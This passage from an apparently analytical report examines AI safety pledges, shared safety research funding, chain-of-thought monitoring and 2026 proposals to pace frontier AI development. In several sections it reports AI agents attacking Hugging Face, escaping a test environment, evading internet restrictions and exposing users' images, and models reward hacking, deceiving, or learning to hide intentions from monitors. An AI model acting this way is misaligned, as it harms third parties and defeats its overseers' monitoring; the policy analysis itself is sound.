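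The point about speed has some merit. The accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, while New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and companies will not have to obey it until 2027. A pledge can also bring in companies that would fight a law. Musk's xAI, which had not signed the 2023 commitments, has now agreed to an outside audit. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that companies need room to innovate in safety as well as in capabilities.

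The point about expertise is weaker. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can learn a great deal about a company's models if the company gives them access, and the accord depends on auditors being able to do so. Police and intelligence agencies are set up to catch people who misuse AI, and are less help when a company's own model breaks into someone else's computers during a test.

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the hacking incidents, and warned that the consequences will grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only liability, regulation and a change in "race dynamics" would reduce the harm. Pascal's objection is more basic than Jia's because it would not ease if the companies proved trustworthy. Even a trustworthy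 company loses customers when it waits and its rival does not.

The signatories disagree about what the accord is for. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start", while David Sacks took it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility". If it is a start, the obvious next step is a rule that applies to everyone. Microsoft, which had stayed out of the accord, asked for such a rule in December. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a debate on whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits.

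LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in the same month Microsoft joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia in signing another voluntary pledge, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. Companies readily sign such pledges because they give up nothing to competitors by doing so. Compulsory testing would be a greater burden, but a company that supports it is at least asking for its rivals to bear the same burden.

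## Safety research shared with universities and public institutes

Signing a pledge puts a company at little disadvantage to its rivals, and funding safety research that everyone can use may not put it at much more. A better way to catch a model that lies works as well at OpenAI as at Anthropic. Economists call such research a public good, because everyone can use it and nobody uses it up. Private companies usually produce too little of public goods.

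### Who pays, and who benefits

Suppose a safety finding costs $10 million to produce and is worth $4 million to each of five companies. The research is worth doing because its total value to them is $20 million, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $6 million. If all five split the cost, each pays $2 million and comes out $2 million ahead. Any one of them would do better by refusing to pay, because the other four would still gain from funding the research at $2.5 million each. The finding also makes people outside these companies safer, and that additional benefit is the main argument for using public money.

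A company that keeps a safety finding secret to recover its costs often gains little. A method for detecting when a model lies doesn't make a rival's model write better code or run more cheaply, so publishing it barely changes the company's lead. Publishing may even benefit the company by helping rivals avoid an accident that could turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power.

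A company that sells itself as the safe choice loses some of its appeal if sharing its research helps rivals catch up on safety. Some findings also reveal how a company trains its models, which is why Anthropic removed so much from METR's assessment. The case for publishing is therefore strongest for tests and monitoring methods.

Companies that race can read the same safety papers as careful ones, but faster safety progress still reduces the gain from racing, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

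### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of the Frontier Model Forum, set up a common fund for outside researchers in October 2023. Philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, also contributed. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund totals more than $10 million and has made two rounds of grants.

In the second round, in December 2025, 11 recipients shared more than $5 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says they were chosen from over 100 proposals. Four of the recipients are universities, including the University of Illinois, which is measuring the hacking risk from AI agents that can operate a computer, and the University of Toronto, which is studying how penalties affect groups of AI agents. Another recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors that look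 for scheming without access to a model's inner workings.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*, the fund also supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed to help show whether a model could assist someone with dangerous work on viruses. A test like this suits a shared fund because every developer needs it but would gain little from owning it.

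The amounts are tiny for the companies involved. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026. At that rate, it spends $10 million in under two hours. The Forum plans to use what remains of the fund for narrowly scoped projects, which suggests the fund is running down.

### The Alignment Project

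Britain's AI Security Institute started a larger fund in July 2025 for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. It began with about £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Canada and Australia.

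The British round was large for the field, at roughly three times what Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in this area, had spent on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that spending at around $12 million.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and awarded grants to 60 projects. It can also provide computing power and credits for commercial models, and the institute's researchers advise recipients. At the launch, DIGIT put the cloud computing credits at up to £5 million.

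One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules, incentives and control over what an AI system remembers could shape its behaviour. Few companies would fund either project because both are so far from a product.

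The project's weakness is that its funding may not continue. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* said in February that a second round would open in the summer. The AI Security Institute later said that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A university cannot easily build a research group on a single round of funding, since a doctorate alone takes several years. According to the institute, the project also normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on agreed milestones. A small independent team may struggle to cover its costs while it waits, though a large university can do so for a month or two.

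It is also unclear how much the companies' money adds to total safety research. OpenAI says its contribution complements its own alignment work. But as with SEMATECH, members may cut their own research by a similar amount. To rule this out, outsiders would need to see a company's safety budget over several years.

### The National AI Research Resource

American academics can apply for computing power through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. In September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run it permanently. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

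To apply for NAIRR Pilot resources, a team writes a proposal of under three pages, which at least two reviewers assess. A successful team hears within three months. It then has 12 months to use what it receives, and must make its results openly available. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, list what was on offer in January. The federally funded machines had about 1,360 Nvidia H100 chips or close equivalents across five sites, along with roughly 2,100 older or weaker Nvidia chips. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic offered access to their models, while Amazon, Google and Nvidia had paused their cloud computing offers.

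By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers Epoch AI tracks, was using about 615,000, about 450 times as many as NAIRR's five sites had combined.

Whether NAIRR has enough computing power depends on the research, but it has far too little to train a frontier model. *The NAIRR Pilot*, a 2024 analysis from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses a figure of about 750 trillion operations a second for one H100. At that rate, all 1,360 chips running nonstop for a year would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a third of the level at which California starts to regulate frontier developers. No single team would ever get all the chips, which other scientists also use.

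Much safety research needs far fewer resources than training a model at full scale. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that showed how an attacker could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. It also describes the National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University, which will let researchers examine the internal computations of large models. A university can do this kind of work on models that anyone can download. But it cannot find out how a safety method behaves when a company trains a model at full scale, and some problems may appear only at that scale.

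Safety is also just one of NAIRR's purposes. Its other showcase projects include spotting crop pests and planning radiotherapy for cervical cancer, and safety researchers compete with those teams for the same chips. The budget may also shrink. The White House requested 54.7 percent less for the NSF for 2027 than in 2026, according to AERA's *President's FY 2027 Budget Request Proposes Deep Cuts to Education Research*, though Congress decides what the agency gets.

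### A joint warning about written reasoning

Researchers can also cooperate by agreeing on what most needs study. In July 2025, 41 authors from rival companies, public institutes, non-profits and universities did this for one safety method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). The paper argued that developers should protect their ability to read a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while it reasons. Its authors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all writing in a personal capacity.

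Their argument starts with the Transformer, the design used by nearly all frontier models. It passes information through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces. The model can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it down. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through text, and a second program can read that text and flag signs of bad intent. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training.

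Monitoring a model's written reasoning is useful but fragile. If developers train a model to make its reasoning look harmless, it may learn to hide its intentions instead of changing them. Heavy training on results alone could make the text drift away from readable English. Models can already do short reasoning without writing it down, and new designs might let them reason without words at all.

Korbak and colleagues asked developers for three things:

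| Request in 2025 | What followed by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Develop standard tests of how well people can monitor a model's reasoning | Researchers and companies produced several tests, but no common standard |
| Publish the results for each model | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published some |
| Weigh the results when deciding what to train and release | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite a large decline |

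Tests soon followed. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed two measures that are easy to run, one of which is how legible the reasoning is. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that most frontier reasoning models are "fairly monitorable", and that reading a model's reasoning works much better than watching only its actions. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* turned the requests into recommended norms for the industry. It added that, "all else equal", developers should prefer designs that need written reasoning.

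When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and said that the model could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible, and Anthropic raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) checked the three companies' disclosures against five indicators. Every indicator appeared in at least one company's disclosures, but no company reported all five.

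In their 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider monitorability alongside other factors and to document the decision if they went ahead with a less readable design. OpenAI arguably did this. The request was easy to agree on because it was mild, and it could not stop a release. The loss of monitorability may be serious. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running at the time.

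Davies and Bearman see a collective action problem here. Most frontier developers seem to value readable reasoning, but each may hesitate to make sacrifices for it without knowing that its rivals will do the same. A model that can reason without words may be faster and more capable, so a company that rules out such designs risks falling behind. Publishing comparable scores would help the companies monitor one another. The criticism OpenAI received over Astra shows that disclosure can damage a company's reputation, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

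Research may reduce the trade-offs involved in keeping models' reasoning readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that made models easier to monitor, including some whose monitorability had already declined. It is not yet known how well the gains hold up after further training or when a model tries to evade the monitor.

### The Singapore Consensus

At a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed priorities for AI safety research. The conference led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which calls for work in three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use. Its contributors came from universities, AI developers, governments and civil society.

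The main follow-up so far is a second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Its contributors include people from the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, the EU's AI Office, India's technology ministry and the Shanghai AI Lab. Agreement between Chinese and Western researchers on a list of priorities has some value when their governments and companies are competing so hard.

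It is much harder to tell whether the list has changed anyone's research. The first edition drew on agendas that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK institute had already published, so a later project that fits the list might have happened anyway. The list is also broad and includes little that any particular organization is expected to do. The paper on written reasoning made specific requests of a few companies, so outsiders could see a year later where those companies had fallen short.

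### What keeps outsiders out

Funding and computing power do not give university researchers access to the inner workings of companies' models. Companies made more than 90 percent of the notable models of 2025, according to Stanford figures quoted in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* (Klosowski, 2026). NAIRR's credits let academics query a commercial model much as customers do, without seeing its training data or internal workings. Press reports suggested that Astra's design lets it do more reasoning without writing it down, but OpenAI has not fully confirmed this, and an academic with an ordinary account cannot check.

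Companies have reasons for withholding their models' full written reasoning. Rivals could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information. The Forum also does not recommend making it public, because a company that expects everyone to read its model's reasoning will be tempted to clean it up. This argument does not apply to showing the reasoning to a few vetted researchers, which Davies and Bearman propose.

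Relying on company support can also make safety research less independent. The Meridian Institute, an independent body, originally ran the AI Safety Fund. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum took over, so an organisation funded by AI companies now manages grants for research on their products. At NAIRR, a committee with a representative of every provider matches projects to resources. Applicants can keep their proposals hidden from companies only if they request government-funded resources alone. A researcher who wants free access to OpenAI's models to expose their flaws may therefore have to show OpenAI the plan first.

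Researchers who hope for a second grant from a company may choose gentler topics, even if the company never rejects a proposal. The Alignment Project is better protected against this because a public institute runs it and OpenAI supplied only about a fifth of the money. Protection would improve further if companies promised model access to whoever wins a grant, without seeing the proposals.

The right to publish is easier to protect when research is publicly funded. NAIRR requires open results, whereas a company that grants deeper access usually wants to review findings before publication. Academics can accept a short delay while the company fixes a flaw, or the removal of a detail that would help an attacker. A veto over conclusions is harder to accept, because a young researcher whose best work stays secret has little to show a hiring committee. The two sides need to agree on publication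 terms in writing before the work starts, when neither knows whether the findings will be embarrassing.

AI companies also draw researchers away from outside organizations. When the paper on written reasoning came out, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked at the UK institute and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research. All three later joined OpenAI, which had dismissed them by October 2026. Companies attract academics with higher pay and the chance to study the newest models with far more computing power. Such moves can improve a company's safety work, but a professor who leaves stops training students and may no longer be free to publish. People also move the other way, and the UK institute has hired former senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

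### Does safety research speed up AI?

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, and publishing it could help every company race. For example, the Alignment Project is funding Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to work on a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. They want its results to follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to steer a model towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether a related change to the Transformer speeds up training and improves performance. If it does, any company could use the change to build stronger models without using the safety research.

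The objection is right about such cases, but what matters is whether the research advances safety more than capabilities. If a finding raises capabilities by one unit and raises the level of capability that safety knowledge can handle by three, the gap between them narrows by two units. If the figures are reversed, the gap widens. Nobody can measure these units for a real project, so funders have to use their judgment. They could ask applicants what a company that cared nothing for safety would do with the result, and give less weight to projects where the answer is that it would train a better model.

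Stopping public safety research would also barely slow capabilities progress. OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development in 2025, and it will find most ways to train faster whether or not a Stanford team publishes one. It has much less commercial reason to fund the safety half of the project. A more serious worry is that safer models are easier to sell. The UK government promoted the Alignment Project partly by arguing that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to adopting AI. If customers trust models more than the research justifies, companies could deploy them in riskier places sooner.

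Much safety research has little of this problem. A virology test measures a model's abilities without improving them, and research on written reasoning can give developers a reason to hold back. The Forum's brief suggests that a company might reject a change that makes its model slightly more capable if it also makes the model's reasoning much harder to read.

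## The 2026 proposals to slow the frontier together

Safety research helps only if it keeps up with the models. In 2026, employees and leaders of the largest AI companies began to argue publicly that this research was falling behind and that the companies needed a way to slow down together.

### What the July statement asked for

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), starts from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. The signatories saw a real risk that capabilities would then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They wanted "the option to buy time" and asked the US government only to help develop the tools for it, so an employee who thought a slowdown would be premature could still sign.

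Some signatories wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the tools without waiting for the US government.

By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that day. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Google employs far more people than Anthropic, so support was probably much more common at Anthropic. But the list also included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Willison later put the total at 1,324. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes an endorsement from Anthropic as a company.

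### Amodei's September essay

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the statement he had signed and called for a slowdown. He did so because AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but Amodei thought that more capable agents with the same motives could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

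People have called for a pause since 2023. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because developers could not have used the time well. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models cheat and deceive, so researchers can now test remedies on them. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

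Amodei's argument is persuasive about laboratory research but less so about institutions. Government testing centres, outside evaluators and state laws all took years to set up, and much of that work did not require a model that could hack. A slower pace from 2023 would have given these institutions more time to develop before such models arrived. The argument could also justify putting off a slowdown forever, because researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. At some point the danger of continuing outweighs what researchers could learn from better models, and Amodei thinks the industry has reached that point.

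The next step in his plan, after embedded evaluators, is for frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He accepts that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. He says companies would gain time for safety work without giving up their commercial position or the American lead.

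His rivals were broadly sympathetic. Altman had told OpenAI's staff a day earlier that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories (Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026)). Two days after the essay, he said that the shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it (Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). The Google scientist Stephanie Chan, in her comment on the employees' statement, had already counted Hassabis among the AI leaders who publicly support the ability to slow down. Musk signed the White House accord later in September, though it sets no limit on pace. Such general support does not commit a company to any speed or date, but it prompted the consumers' lawsuit.

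### The November sequel

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, five weeks before Democrats were due to take control of Congress. It proposes five principles for a federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
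| Testing | Compulsory tests by the government or testers it licenses, with the power to block releases, internal use and training |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access at every frontier developer |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | For example, a wait before a much more capable model may help to build its successors |
| Pacing | Limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry |

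The power to block training and internal use is the biggest change from Amodei's proposal in June, which covered only releases. It would apply to models like the ones that broke out of OpenAI's test environment. The pacing principle is the vaguest of the five. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security." The permitted pace would then depend on safety work, so a company that got better at safety could move faster.

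Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and wants careless companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the federal law. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Such a law will be difficult to pass. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation Congress enacted.

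Anthropic has also started applying parts of the plan to itself. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on improving future models. Anthropic also delayed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that Anthropic needed the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

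Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said these limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases, in a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). The Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, notes that OpenAI's plan has less detail than Anthropic's and does not mention government intervention. The plan also requires measuring how far a model exceeds human intelligence, and there is no agreed way to do that.

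### What a limit could measure

Any limit on pace needs a number that outsiders can check. The limits in this table are only illustrations:

| Measure | Possible limit | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No training run above a set number of operations | Use more efficient methods, or improve the model after the main run |
| Test scores | No model above a set score until safeguards catch up | Train the model to do badly on the test |
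| Share of research done by AI | AI does no more than a set share of the work | Relabel AI's work as testing or safety research |
| Time between releases | At least six months between major models | Keep training, and use new models internally |

Computing power is the easiest of these to count, but counting it misses much of the progress. If companies were limited to the computing power they use today and better methods then doubled what each operation achieves, they could train a model that would previously have needed twice the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Tenobrus, who believes that such efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

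Test scores measure what people worry about more closely, as long as the model performs as well as it can. A limit on AI's share of research would address self-improvement directly, but that share is hard to measure when an engineer and a model write a program together. Even METR could only guess at how much of Anthropic's acceleration was due to AI.

A minimum time between releases is the easiest rule to check but probably the worst. It delays customers' access to new models without slowing research, so a company has sole use of its newest model for longer.

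OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested another measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives some probability p to what actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of

−log p

over the whole text, so a lower number means better prediction. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.91 means that the model typically gives the right continuation a probability of about 40 percent, and 0.76 means about 47 percent.

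overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. Companies could agree, for instance, that nobody goes below 0.70 until outside testers have approved the safeguards.

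Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of capability, because written reasoning makes a model more capable without improving its perplexity. A company could stop at 0.70 and keep making its model better at reasoning. According to 凤凰网, Pachocki also concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and OpenAI measured them on its own private code, so outsiders cannot check them. An evaluator could solve much of this by running every company's models on the same secret text and scoring them per character. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the numbers shows competitors where OpenAI stands. The disclosure is more meaningful than another expression of support for pacing because OpenAI accepted that disadvantage.

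### The AI Futures Project's design

The forecasting group behind AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* spent about a week after the July statement working out how the US government could pace American companies. It calls its proposals tentative, but they are unusually specific. The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies have to use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models. A more lasting rule would divide the computing power:

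- at least 70 percent for serving outside customers
- at least 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes
- the remaining 5 percent for anything else, including more capable models

OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and development in 2025, so this would be a drastic cut. The group assumes that the safety research would also produce some advances in capabilities, worth about another 5 percent.

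If companies must publish the results, auditors don't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used its safety share to build better models would fund the work alone and then have to share the results with its competitors. But companies would also avoid using their best secret methods in safety experiments, which could make the experiments less relevant to their real models. The group therefore suggests starting at about 5 percent and letting auditors approve some redactions.

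Companies would look for ways around the 70 percent rule too. A company could sell computing power to an outside firm that generates training data and sends it back, or it could train on records of its customers' conversations. The group would ban both and give auditors enough access to check for them. It is harder to stop a company from stockpiling training data before a pause begins.

As an alternative to the quotas, the group would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research. Anthropic's waiting period uses the same idea but lasts 14 days. If a company takes 90 days to build a model with the help of the previous one, a 14-day wait lengthens that cycle by at most 16 percent, and by less if engineers keep working with older models in the meantime. If AI cuts the cycle to 30 days, the same wait lengthens it by up to 47 percent. A fixed wait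 therefore has little effect at today's speeds and a larger one if self-improvement makes development much faster. People who doubt that this will happen have little reason to object, as AI Futures Project points out about its own version.

The group would ideally limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might cap it at 1 percent a month. Three companies at that cap would have a combined chance of about 40 percent of causing a catastrophe within 17 months. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group considers such a high cap because, in its example, a race at full speed carries a 75 percent risk, and it doubts that the United States, acting alone, could get the risk far below 40 percent while staying ahead of China.

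Unlike a quota, a limit on risk would reward a company for choosing a slower but safer design. But the risk estimates would be guesses, and companies or politicians could pressure the people making them. Quotas look like the better place to start, because whether a company used 70 percent of its chips for customers is a matter of fact. Their main weakness is that most of the delay comes while models are still relatively weak, when extra time is less useful.

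The group's members disagree about whether to slow down sharply now, but all of them favour trying out milder limits immediately. They are confident that a sharp slowdown would be right once AI can fully automate programming. Their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030.

### Promises that wait for one another

AI companies have mostly offered to slow down only if others do too, as Anthropic did in June and Altman did in September. Fortune (2026) quotes a stricter version of Anthropic's condition, which requires "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to stop under the same conditions.

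If A promises to slow down when B does, and B promises to slow down when A does, both may slow down. But they would also keep their promises if neither ever slowed down, so each can race for years and truthfully say that it is waiting for the other.

With more companies, the outcome can depend on a single one. Imagine five companies that need to see 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others slow down before they join. Each is waiting for at least one other, so none slows down. Now suppose that one of the two most willing companies slows down regardless. The other follows, then the company that needed two, then the remaining two. But if the company that needed two had needed three, only the first two would have slowed down, and they would have lost ground to the others.

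This example assumes that companies can see one another slow down. A company that wants to keep its promise might never learn that its condition had been met. A condition that covers several countries is especially hard to meet, because one foreign developer can block it by refusing inspection. Anthropic also wrote only that it "expects" it would slow down, which leaves it free to decide otherwise.

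A common starting date would help companies slow down together. Each could give an evaluator a signed commitment that takes effect only when enough others have signed, so that none has to go first. They could also do so in small steps. AI Futures Project thinks risk assessments that everyone trusts might make gradual slowing possible, though any one company could restart the race.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a small step of this kind that did not depend on anyone else. It partly answers what the newsletter The AI Daily Brief found to be the most common complaint about the July statement, that the signatories could simply stop. However, a company is unlikely to slow down a lot unless others follow.

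### Objections to a common slowdown

Another common complaint was that the leading companies wanted the government to lock everyone else out. How fair that complaint is depends on the type of limit. Under a ceiling on capability, companies that are behind can keep improving until they reach it, so the leaders lose much of their advantage, whereas a percentage quota preserves it. On Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, a 5 percent share would leave OpenAI the equivalent of about 87,000 H100 chips for capability research and SpaceXAI about 31,000, the same ratio as before. The 70 percent rule would be even worse for a newcomer with no customers to serve. A quota would need an exemption for small developers, and a ceiling is fairer if outsiders can measure capability well enough.

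Some people object to companies setting their own pace. Amodei largely agrees, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But the government was already slowing some products case by case, so doing nothing would not leave the pace to the market. Fortune reported in July that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, with few rules or explanations. A published limit that applies to every company would be easier to challenge and harder to use against a disfavoured one.

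Mowshowitz also worries that Anthropic pushes its rivals to go faster. The company tries to stay near the front so that others will copy its good practices, but Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". If Anthropic's safety practices are still far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes, getting rivals to copy them does too little good to justify a faster race.

The most serious practical objection is that American law does not bind Chinese developers. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if American companies stopped, since much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. A slowdown by the United States alone could therefore gain a year at most. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter controls on chips, remote access to data centres and distillation. Racing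 also protects the lead less than it seems to if China can steal the finished model. A company that uses the time to secure its weights, as Anthropic says it is doing, might end up further ahead.

Another objection is that pacing would hurt people who would benefit from faster progress. Supporters reply that they are not trying to slow ordinary improvements. Daniel Eth, in a post Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pacing to declining to attach a rocket engine that would take a car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour. The AI Futures quotas would also keep most chips serving hospitals, scientists and other customers, though some patients would still wait longer for a cure.

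Even so, a delay can be very valuable. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75 percent of the world's population. Suppose advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, which is extremely optimistic. A one-year delay would still save more lives in expectation than it lost if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. But a year in which companies did no extra safety work might not lower that risk.

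### Has any company slowed down?

OpenAI has paused at least twice. According to Axios, Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI later disclosed that in September it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable model, which hurt its competitive position. 凤凰网 reports that this second pause followed a series of incidents, including one in which an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions, reached public chatbot services and exposed users' images. Such pauses are more like emergency responses than pacing, but they show that a leading company can stop for a while and remain a leading company.

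Anthropic's delay is harder to assess, because only Anthropic knows what it would otherwise have done. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem alarmed, although a single day's price can move for many reasons.

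Even a genuine six-week delay is small compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic stopped all development for six weeks and worked at the doubled speed that METR estimated for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as before. It would have to stop for half the year to return to its old pace.

The available measurements all indicate faster progress. OpenAI's perplexity figures show a steep acceleration in 2026, and the company thinks another burst of pretraining advances could come as early as 2027. It released GPT-6 Astra in September, the month of its pause, and by 18 November overfeed.news was listing GPT-6.2 Astra. METR's study of Anthropic ended in October, before the delay began, so it could not have detected any later slowdown. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any frontier developer's overall rate of progress has fallen.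 METR's evaluators at Anthropic could check the delay by comparing the company's computing records with its plans from early November.

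## Whether competition law lets rivals agree on safety

Anthropic didn't need anyone's permission to delay its next model in November 2026. If it had first agreed with OpenAI that both would wait, the two companies might have broken American competition (antitrust) law, even if their reasons were good. Restraint holds best when rivals commit to it and monitor one another, but judges are most suspicious of such agreements.

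### What the Sherman Act forbids

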